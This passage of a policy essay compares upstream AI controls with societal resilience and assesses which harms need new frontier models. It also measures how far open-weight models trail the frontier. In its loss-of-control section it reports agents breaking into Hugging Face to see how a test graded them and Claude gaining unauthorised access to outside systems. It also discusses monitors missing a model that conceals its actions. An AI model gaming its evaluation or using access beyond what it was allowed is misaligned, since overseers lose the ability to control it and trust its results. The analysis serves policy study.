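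By this test, the EU's AI Act has the first two marks but lacks the third, because it went through the ordinary legislative process. President Biden's 2023 order arguably had all three, although it required little of developers. The marks are therefore a better guide to a measure's legitimacy than to the burden it imposes. Kapoor and Narayanan seem to allow for this, since they placed a rumoured executive order on voluntary pre-release testing low on their scale and thought it could give defenders time. President Trump signed such an order in early June, asking developers to let government agencies test models for 30 days before release, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026).

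Kapoor and Narayanan call chip export controls "a modest intervention" because countries routinely restrict exports of sensitive goods. But they think these controls do little to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, since open-weight models and access to hosted ones leave the public at most a few months behind the frontier. Counting hosted models this way is somewhat unfair to the case for frontier controls, because a developer's filters can keep customers from using a dangerous capability.

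To keep an ability scarce permanently, they argue, a government would have to go much further and restrict open-weight models and even access to capable hosted ones, probably through licences that gave officials continuing power over releases. They ask supporters of controls to specify where the restrictions would stop, and whether they would include approval for every new model or limits on AI researchers' movement between countries. They expect such powers to become permanent because AI will not be the last powerful technology with both good and bad uses.

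Controls have not always expanded, since the United States dropped both the Biden order and the AI Diffusion Framework. But it recently extended its chip controls to remote computing, the sort of expansion that Kapoor and Narayanan predict. By November 2026, Meyers, in *Where the Weight Lies*, was asking what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether it was possible. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, is more hopeful and thinks export controls can still play a limited role at the right chokepoints.

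Kapoor and Narayanan argue that relying on one chokepoint is itself dangerous. If a breakthrough makes models much cheaper to train and governments have prepared nothing else, everyone becomes vulnerable at once. Their earlier essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), adds that leaked weights or failed safety training could have the same effect. It also warns that restrictions would leave fewer competing models, so one flaw could affect a great many applications, much as worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

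This is a good argument against relying on controls alone. It counts against using them at all only if they crowd out other preparation. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that this could happen as money and political effort go into restricting models. That is plausible, but a government can restrict models and prepare in other ways at the same time, and Toner's plan requires both.

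### Encryption and software-testing tools

Kapoor and Narayanan also draw on earlier attempts to restrict digital technology. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software, proposed back doors that would let it read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

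Encryption is an imperfect parallel because it mainly protects the people who use it. Tools for finding software flaws are a closer match. Fuzzers feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it fail, while symbolic execution engines work out which inputs lead to each path through the code. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that such tools have for years found flaws at a scale no human could match, and that anyone could download them. Defenders had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems, so the tools mostly strengthened security.

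The internet's early security problems were still expensive. Kapoor and Narayanan recall 15-year-olds bringing down leading shopping sites and search engines. A writer in Lawfare who led a bank's response to several worms cites an estimate that worms caused over $250 billion (in 2025 dollars) in losses between 1999 and 2004. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, see important parallels between that period and 2026. But they think the stakes are higher now, because societies depend far more on digital systems and AI's cyber abilities are advancing much faster.

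A fuzzer also leaves most of an attack to a person, whereas an AI agent can find a flaw and then exploit it. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cyberattacks, and that attackers may gain the advantage.

### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm, adapt to it and recover. They would pay for AI-assisted security testing of schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and reward experts who report flaws in other products as well as those of tech companies. They would guard against biological attacks by focusing on the steps that come after getting information, such as buying materials and using specialised equipment. Much of this would help whether or not an attacker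 had used AI.

Bernardi and colleagues describe a chain in which developers create a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and further damage follows. Upstream controls act on the first two steps, while adaptation measures take those steps as given and try to reduce the harm that results.

Suppose our fraudster already has an open-weight model that writes convincing fake bank messages. Society can avoid some harmful uses by making them harder or less attractive, such as by keeping customers' contact details private and prosecuting fraud. It can defend against the messages with filters and warnings. If a customer pays anyway, the bank can remedy some of the damage by recovering or refunding the money.

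Bernardi and colleagues apply the same scheme to larger harms:

| Harm | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faked media in an election | Criminalise election interference; have social media users prove they are human | Record where images come from; detect AI-made content | Investigate openly; in extreme cases, rerun the election |
| Terrorist cyberattack on infrastructure | Detect intrusions; cooperate internationally on prosecution | Use AI to find and fix flaws; share warnings | Provide backup power; practise restarting the grid; compensate victims |
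| AI making major decisions without effective oversight | Limit automation until systems prove trustworthy | Require human involvement; audit decisions; protect whistleblowers | Remove harmful systems from their roles; share incident reports |

The remedy for a loss of oversight looks the weakest, because people can remove a harmful system only while they still have power over it. Bernardi and colleagues describe a gradual process in which institutions come to rely on AI because it seems more efficient. Remedies would help much less against a sudden takeover, which supports Toner's decision to exempt that risk.

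Bernardi and colleagues see adaptation as a complement to controls, and worry that readers might take their paper as a reason to neglect controls. They compare controls to cutting carbon emissions, and adaptation to preparing for a warmer climate. Lennart Heim, who helped write the main papers on compute governance and falling training costs, also co-wrote this one, so evidently someone can support upstream controls without relying on them alone.

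### Where Toner and Kapoor and Narayanan part

Toner and *AI as Normal Technology* differ most clearly on open-weight models. Toner is glad that they arrive late, while the essay lists open releases among the measures that promote resilience, along with competition between developers and having several regulators. The essay concedes that these measures might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but recommends pursuing them cautiously for now. Kapoor and Narayanan have since accepted that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, but they worry much more than Toner does about what a government might do with the power to delay releases.

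Kapoor and Narayanan also treat loss of control as less of a special case than Toner does. Toner separates it from misuse because adaptation may not work against it, whereas they prefer to identify specific dangers, such as cyberattacks by AI agents, and build defences against each.

More recently, Kapoor and Narayanan have moved somewhat closer to Toner. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and agree that slowing change can gain valuable time. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they plan to test regularly whether it can. But they also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They call resilience the most neglected defence and criticise people who treat slower progress as the main way to keep society safe.

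### When adaptation may fail

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience needs legislation, funding, early warnings and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US federal government is not known for doing these things well. Restricting a few AI companies is easier, since a president can try it alone. Humpal, Noyes and Valentine (2026), in *Resilience Without Capacity*, criticise the US cyber strategy for depending on capabilities that the country is cutting. Many organisations that need protection are also badly placed to adapt. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes companies that rely heavily on old software and have too few security staff.

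Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if controls can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by only a few months, governments should urgently invest in resilience. But such a short delay is also a reason to doubt that resilience will arrive in time. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. A hospital that needs five years to replace its old software will not finish during a six-month delay. The best reply is that much of the work can start before anyone knows which model will be dangerous, since measures such as backup power and DNA screening are useful whichever model it is.

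If several new kinds of attack arrive within a few years, together with economic disruption, international conflict and AI systems that people may not be able to control, Toner writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." She also worries that somebody could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, a problem that delaying the next release would not address.

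Some harms are also too large to absorb one at a time. When organisations defend themselves separately, an attacker who breaks into one hospital does not necessarily get into the others, but a contagious pathogen can spread from a single failure. Biology is therefore as hard a case for this view as it was for the frontier view.

### Five questions of fact

Toner, Pilz and colleagues, and Kapoor and Narayanan all accept that training gets cheaper and that society should prepare for what follows. How much upstream controls can add depends largely on five questions:

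1. **Which harms need new frontier models?** Rules on future training runs cannot prevent what people can already do with the models they have.
2. **How long do open-weight models take to catch up, and do chip controls make it longer?** A lag of two years would allow much more preparation than a lag of four months.
3. **How much computing power does it take to run a dangerous model?** Chip controls may still hinder an attacker who needs a rack of data-center chips, but not one who needs only a laptop.
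4. **What can anyone change after release?** Developers keep far more control over hosted models than over open-weight ones.
5. **Do defenders use the time they gain?** Six months' delay does little for a power company that leaves its systems as they were.

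## Which harms need new frontier models and which do not

To tell whether a harm needs new frontier models, we can ask whether it would stop, level off or keep growing if no developer ever trained a model stronger than today's best. People would keep the copies of models they already have, and could still fine-tune them, connect them to other software and find new uses for them. Companies behind the frontier could still catch up.

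No government is about to impose such a freeze, but it is the most that rules on future training could achieve. If a harm would keep growing under a complete freeze, a milder rule won't stop it either. But a harm that a freeze would prevent might still occur under a reporting duty or a safety test.

Deepfakes, child abuse imagery and fraud need only models people can already run on cheap hardware. Biased decisions, surveillance and dependence on chatbots depend mostly on how somebody operates a model. Models can give serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons once they reach a certain level of ability, and that help remains available afterwards. A disastrous loss of human control depends mainly on systems nobody has built yet.

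### Sexual deepfakes and child abuse imagery

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted ready-made tools for producing fake images of particular people. They searched Civitai, a website where people share image models, for entries tagged "Celebrity" and found 34,439, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Some of the targets were not famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers also hand-labelled about 2,000 deepfake models from Civitai and the larger model-sharing site Hugging Face, and found that 96% depicted women.

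The counts do not show how many images people made or how many were sexual. About 5,000 of the entries were tagged "sexy", but Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to hide what a model was for.

Most of these tools are small add-ons called LoRAs. The maker trains a small set of extra numbers that steer an open-weight image model towards one person's face, without changing the model itself. According to online guides, this takes 20 to 30 pictures, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and as little as 15 minutes. A freeze on frontier training would leave all of this available.

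Compute thresholds would not have covered the underlying models either. An early version of Stable Diffusion, a popular family of open-weight image models, took 150,000 hours of training on Nvidia's A100 chips, according to its documentation. Even if the chips had run at full speed throughout, they would have performed less than 2 × 10^23 FLOP, about a sixtieth of the EU's threshold.

New models have nevertheless made the problem worse. Uploads of deepfake tools jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a better image model that was also cheap to adapt. In the researchers' sample, collected around the end of that year, people had downloaded Flux deepfake add-ons from Civitai about 722,000 times, compared with 759,000 times for Stable Diffusion add-ons, although Stable Diffusion had been available for two years longer.

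Something similar happened with child sexual abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that the British charity's analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. The total rose by only 14%, according to the charity's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), so the number of still images must have fallen, from roughly 7,000 to about 4,600. That fall may mean little, because the counts depend on where analysts look. The rise in videos is too steep to dismiss on those grounds, and better video models are the most likely reason for it.

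A freeze in 2024 might therefore have kept realistic abuse videos rare for longer, but only if it had covered image and video generators as well as the largest language models, which lawmakers mainly had in mind. A freeze now would come after the ability to make them has spread. In December 2025, the foundation's analysts found 202 add-on models on a single dark-web forum, some of them trained on pictures of known victims. The files are small and easy to share privately, and they work offline.

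AI material is still a small part of the abuse imagery the foundation handles, but it is growing. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives 491 reports containing AI material in 2025, up from 193. Children are also reporting more fake sexual images of themselves. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* gives 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, though some of those fakes may not involve AI.

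Later controls, such as website bans and criminal law, can do more here. A single user had uploaded 975 of the Civitai deepfake models, so banning a few prolific uploaders would remove a noticeable share. Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned all models of real people in May 2025, but by July users had reposted about 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, according to the news site 404 Media. Criminal law can reach people whom a website can't. The British government proposed a new offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool that generates child abuse images. It would cover an offline copy on a home computer, though police would have to find the computer to enforce it.

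Britain is also allowing bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation to test models for this kind of misuse before release. This upstream control is sensible because the next Flux could bring another jump. Testers check what a model can produce, whatever its size.

### Fraud

Evidence on fraud is more scattered. Police record what a victim lost, but often nobody can tell what wrote the message. Individual cases show that old tools are good enough for fraud. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues.

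Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more recent operations, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, criminals built a network of fake dating apps to defraud users. In another, a French-speaking criminal used a stolen access key to work on an online shop that sold stolen payment cards and showed buyers a map of the victims' addresses.

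Under a freeze, fraud would probably keep growing as more criminals adopted existing tools, and banks and phone companies would have to do most of the work to contain it. A call to a known number before the transfer might have prevented the fraud at Arup.

### Biased decisions, surveillance and dependence on chatbots

The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff should examine more closely. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The country's data protection regulator found this discriminatory and fined the authority €2.75 million in 2021. By then the authority had stopped using nationality in this way, and the government had resigned over the wider scandal, in which officials had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud.

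The model was tiny compared with today's language models, so limits on frontier training would have been irrelevant. The harm came from the information officials put into it and how they used the results. It helped that outsiders eventually learned how the authority was choosing people and that a regulator had the power to punish the authority. The EU's rules for high-risk applications are meant to make such discoveries routine, so their delay until December 2027 matters more for this harm than anything in the rules on very large models.

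Surveillance can also cause harm without new frontier models. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, the system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused customers because of them. In December 2023, the commission banned the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the system's photographs and any algorithms built from them.

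Newer models make some surveillance cheaper because they can read and sort material that human analysts once had to. Anthropic found people using Claude to build systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* links cases across the company's report to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. Anthropic could shut these projects down because Claude is a hosted model. No developer can cut off a government that runs an open-weight model on its own servers, and the regulators who might object usually answer to that government. There may be nobody able to act against state surveillance at the point where action would work best, which is some argument for restricting what such governments can buy. But the chips they need to monitor a population may not be the ones they would need to train a frontier model.

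Dependence on chatbots is newer and less well measured. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, found that over a third of people in the UK had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. Most of that use is probably harmless. The best-known case of harm concerns Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters. In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued the company after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She said he had become emotionally dependent on one of the chatbots over several months. In November 2025, the company stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters.

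The company runs the chatbots and checks users' ages, so it was able to make that change across its whole service without retraining anything. It did so more than a year after the lawsuit, and a company that earns money from long conversations has an obvious reason to delay. Dependence would probably grow under a freeze, because current chatbots are already good enough company for many people and companies can make a product harder to stop using without a more capable model.

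### Cyberattacks

Models became useful to serious hackers over about two years. In early 2024, the best ones completed just over 10% of the UK AI Security Institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks. By late 2025, they completed half on average, and one model was the first to complete tasks that usually need ten years of experience. The length of the tasks models could complete alone, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months. Those figures are now a year old, so models are certainly more capable now.

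Anthropic's cases show how attackers have used AI, whereas a test score shows only what a model could contribute to an attack. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware, and rewrote the malware until none did. Defenders used to gain some time whenever they learned to recognise a tool, because the attacker had to build another by hand, but automation removes much of that delay.

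Other attackers were criminals looking for easy targets. One downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. Another used AI agents for nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 companies, in about 34 hours.

These attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and points to their strict safeguards. The safeguards may be the reason, but it is equally possible that the attackers didn't need better models. Either way, halting the training of new frontier models would leave the attackers with the models they already used.

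Controls on frontier training would not keep the number of cyberattacks at today's level. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out most of an attack by itself. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same method among every kind of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, and anyone could download software that reproduced much of it. Better models explain some of this spread, but much of it seems to come from people copying a method that worked.

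Anthropic picked its most notable cases and sees only what happens on its own service. It would not see someone use an open-weight model to attack a hospital. The cases are therefore better evidence of what attackers can do than of how often they do it.

A freeze on new frontier models could still limit the severity of a single attack, since the next generation may be able to attack well-defended targets that current models can't. But it would also keep those models from defenders, and nobody has settled whether attackers or defenders would make better use of them. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI may soon make widespread attacks possible, and that this is reason enough to act urgently without waiting for certainty.

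The company hosting the model is best placed to intervene in attacks that use present models, but it can't always tell who is using an account. One gang stole a victim's access key to an AI service and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, so the attacks appeared to come from the account's real owner. After the host, responsibility lies with the owners of the targeted systems, and some of the fixes, such as developers not leaving passwords in their apps, require no AI policy.

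### Biological weapons

With biology, it is much less clear whether models have crossed the line already. A freeze would be worth most just before they do.

The UK AI Security Institute tested models and people with doctorates on more than 280 open-ended biology questions. Models overtook the experts in 2024 and were up to 60% ahead by 2025. The questions test knowledge, and many people with that knowledge could not carry out the laboratory work.

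In another of the institute's studies, people with no scientific background tried to write a plan for a virology procedure, some with a frontier model and some with only the internet. The odds of a workable plan were 4.7 times as high with the model. (If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the model group would have.) The confidence interval is wide, from 2.8 to 7.9, but even the lower end is a substantial effect. The institute has also checked some model-written plans in a laboratory and found them feasible. At the time, models still failed at other parts of biological design, where they could find the right pieces but not reliably assemble them in order.

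*Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, to have been well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a skilled person do dangerous biological research. The company says it can no longer give that assurance for today's models, and it has restricted a wide range of biological questions on them, including many that legitimate researchers would ask.

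Ortutay also describes a request for help with a grant application, which Anthropic's systems blocked. The research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, so that it spread more easily and evaded immunity. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who saw the company's report before publication, regards the findings as real-world evidence that bad actors are trying to use advanced AI covertly, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. That may go too far for this case, because Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* notes that the company does not allege that the researchers meant harm, and such work can also lead to vaccines.

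If Anthropic is right about its models, a freeze at the end of 2025 might have prevented any model from providing serious help with biological weapons. A freeze at the end of 2026 might be too late, since nobody can rule out that some model already provides it. In that case, the ability would remain and get cheaper, the problem Helen Toner describes with fixed-capability targets. If only hosted models had the ability, though, their developers could keep blocking these requests.

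A stronger model might still make things worse, by helping with steps where current models fail or by making a more dangerous design achievable. The case for controls on chips and frontier training is therefore better here than it is for hacking, where attackers have shown for months that current models are good enough.

In *AI risks from non-state actors*, the Chinese scholar Qi Haotian replies to Chan that the worst risks tend to arise where governance is fragmented, more than at the limits of the technology. He thinks biological design tools are most dangerous when combined with poorly supervised laboratories, materials that cross borders easily and practical know-how that people share online. This seems right about present models, since a good plan is useless to somebody who can't obtain the materials. The argument is less reassuring about future models, which may provide some of the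 missing know-how.

### Loss of human control

Small losses of control have already happened. During a test in 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, got access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find out how the test was grading them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

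Better precautions would prevent a repeat of these incidents, but a freeze wouldn't, because the models that caused them already exist. Kapoor and Narayanan think that known methods of restricting and monitoring agents would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and they want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. As with biased decisions, the operator can fix the problem but may need some pressure to do so.

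Present AI systems probably couldn't cause a catastrophe. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against human intentions was low. The reviewers, who work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave as their best guess that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and to its training of the models to behave well.

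The reviewers also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light because they worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but requested no redactions.

Anthropic's own argument also relies on its models having limited abilities. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. It then addresses how likely the models are to have harmful aims and whether the company would catch them in time. One limitation it lists is that abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models get larger.

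If the risk is low mainly because the models can't do enough, every stronger model makes it less safe to assume that the risk is still low. A freeze would keep that assumption about as safe as it is now for as long as the freeze lasted, although people might get more out of existing models by running them differently. By this test, then, upstream controls do best against this harm.

Nobody knows how many more generations of models it would take. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined a related question, how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that models'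 AI research abilities were also getting harder to measure. If AI does much of the work of building its successor, there could be little time between a model too weak to be dangerous and a dangerous one.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says the science of loss-of-control risk is at an early stage and thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. Companies can train a model to do well on tests of good behaviour without learning much about how it would behave elsewhere. She notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety, so a partial, voluntary version of the freeze has already happened.

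Kapoor and Narayanan draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same incidents. The agents misbehaved openly and hid their traces badly while they were still far from causing serious harm. Society had a warning, and the public reacted fiercely. If later failures also build up gradually, companies can improve their control methods as they go.

This argument's weak point is that somebody has to notice the warnings. Anthropic didn't find one of its four incidents, from January 2026, until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the relevant ones. A later search of 481 million found nothing else as serious. But those models weren't trying to conceal what they had done, and an AI that was would be much harder to find among that many transcripts.

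Anthropic considers catastrophe more likely to come from its own staff's use of a model than from customers' use. Inside the company, a model may help write software and run research. If that is right, a rule that applies only when a model goes on sale would come too late. Duties would have to begin during training or before the developer uses the model internally, which is earlier than for most other harms.

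### Harms that grow with use alone

Some harms fit this scheme badly because a model that never changes can still do more damage every year as people use it more. If an agent does something seriously wrong once in every million tasks, that will happen about once every hundred days at 10,000 tasks a day, and about ten times a day at ten million. The UK AI Security Institute has found that people are giving agents more high-stakes work, such as transferring assets, so each mistake may also do more harm.

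Rules about training don't affect this kind of growth. A limit on chips might slow it, because every task takes computing power, but it would slow harmless tasks just as much. A freeze on new models could make matters worse for a while, because some firms are presumably waiting for the next model before they rebuild their work around AI, and without one they would start with the current model.

The gradual loss of oversight that Bernardi and colleagues describe, as institutions come to rely on AI, is the hardest harm to classify. Current models are good enough to start this process, and institutions would be more tempted to hand over further decisions to better ones. This loss of oversight therefore belongs partly with the harm from the Dutch benefits model and partly with loss of control. An institution's leaders can keep people in charge, but probably only in the early stages.

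A harm can also stop requiring a frontier model over time. In early 2024, only frontier models could make convincing video, but by the end of 2025 offenders were producing thousands of abuse videos. Help with biological weapons may now be undergoing the same change. The answers below are for late 2026.

| Harm | If nobody trained a stronger model | Where action can work |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes and abuse imagery | Keeps growing, though new forms would arrive more slowly | Tests of new image and video models; sites that host add-ons; criminal law |
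| Fraud | Keeps growing | Banks, phone and email companies; police |
| Biased decisions | Continues, and grows as more organisations automate | The organisation using the system; its regulator |
| Surveillance | Continues, and grows as it gets cheaper | Hosts of models; regulators and courts, where they are independent |
| Dependence on chatbots | Probably grows | The company running the chatbot |
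| Cyberattacks | More attacks, but a limit on how capable each one gets | Hosts of models; owners of the systems under attack |
| Biological weapons | Levels off if models have not crossed the line; otherwise the ability stays and spreads | Training and release of new models; hosts; suppliers of DNA and laboratory materials |
| Incidents with present agents | Grow as companies use more agents | The company running the agents |
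| Gradual loss of oversight | Grows more slowly | Institutions that hand decisions to AI |
| Catastrophic loss of control | Probably does not happen | Training, and the developer's own use before release |

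## How far open-weight models trail the frontier, and whether chip controls set the distance

When a hosted model gains a dangerous ability, its developer can filter requests and close accounts. This protection lasts only until someone publishes the weights of a similarly capable model. For hacking, and perhaps soon for biological weapons, much of the benefit that rules on chips and training can offer comes from delaying that second model. The time between the two models, called the open-weight lag, ranges from two to ten months in measurements from 2026.

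### Measuring the lag

Researchers measure the lag by counting the time between an open-weight model's release and that of the first hosted model that scored at least as well on the same test. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. The model scored 337 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's general ability index. Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier.

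After an open-weight release, the lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. By December 3 it was 93 days. Anthropic had meanwhile released Fable 5.2, which scored 368, and nobody knows how long open-weight models will take to match that score. A hospital's security staff would like to know when today's best hacking model will have a downloadable equivalent, but the method only measures how long the last such wait was.

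Other researchers have applied the method to different tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index and averages the lag over several months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), focuses on hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* also focuses on hacking, but uses a separate Epoch index. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) for SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, compares models on agent tasks such as software engineering and web research. The GLM models in the table come from Z.ai, another Chinese company.

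| Measurement | Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Many benchmarks | Average of the best | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Agents' work | Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 | 4.8 and 6 months |
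| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | General index | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

### Why the figures differ

Estimates of the lag differ partly because open-weight models trail further on some abilities than on others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, compared with four months on its general index.

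AISI got two different figures for how far GLM-5.2 trails the frontier. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular hacking skill, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. AISI also ran models in simulated company networks and counted how many steps of an attack each completed. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled, and on average got only as far as the older Opus 4.5.

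AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. Still, the result is not surprising, because small differences in error rate matter most in long attacks. An attacker who wants an open-weight model to carry out a whole attack unsupervised may have to wait longer than the general indexes suggest.

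Open-weight models can also be far less capable than the frontier even when they trail it by only a few months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. That is consistent with the four-month lag AISI found. GLM-5.2 came out in June and matched models from February, but in April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

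At least one open-weight model soon came close to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic describes as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. About five months after Mythos Preview was announced, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

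Barry's estimate that GLM-5.3 trails by six to seven months may differ from this mostly because of when the count ends. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say Barry compared the best open-weight model in October with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before mid-October is mid-March to mid-April, close to when Mythos Preview arrived.

The measured lag depends on how familiar developers are with the tests. An analysis of 17 benchmarks measured the time between a hosted model passing a set score and an open-weight model passing the same score. The recent lag was four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private tests, whose questions developers mostly can't see. A likely reason is that some developers of open-weight models train on the public questions or close imitations of them.

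Private tests may overstate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside cloud companies, where a faulty setup can lower a model's score. Some closed developers have also had access to supposedly private questions. But experience with real work, like the private tests, suggests that open-weight models trail closed ones. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own mix of benchmarks, yet they still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because of the software around it.

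Estimates of the lag are also noisy, because models arrive one at a time and a small difference in score can change the estimate by months. Epoch gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. If K2.6 had scored 1.6 points lower, it would have matched OpenAI's GPT-5, which was by then more than eight months old. Epoch's error range for K2.6 is 148 to 159.

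This makes it hard to say whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and find that in each new era, open models have taken half as long as in the previous one to match the closed model that began it. But three eras provide few data points, and the result depends on which models one picks as the starting points. AISI also finds that the gap has narrowed, from a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The 17-benchmark analysis instead found that the lag was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since. Epoch's average rose from three months to four, too small a change to mean much.

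For planning defences, it seems fair to estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by three to six months on tasks that resemble public benchmarks, and by six to ten months on long or unfamiliar ones.

### Models that are not yet public

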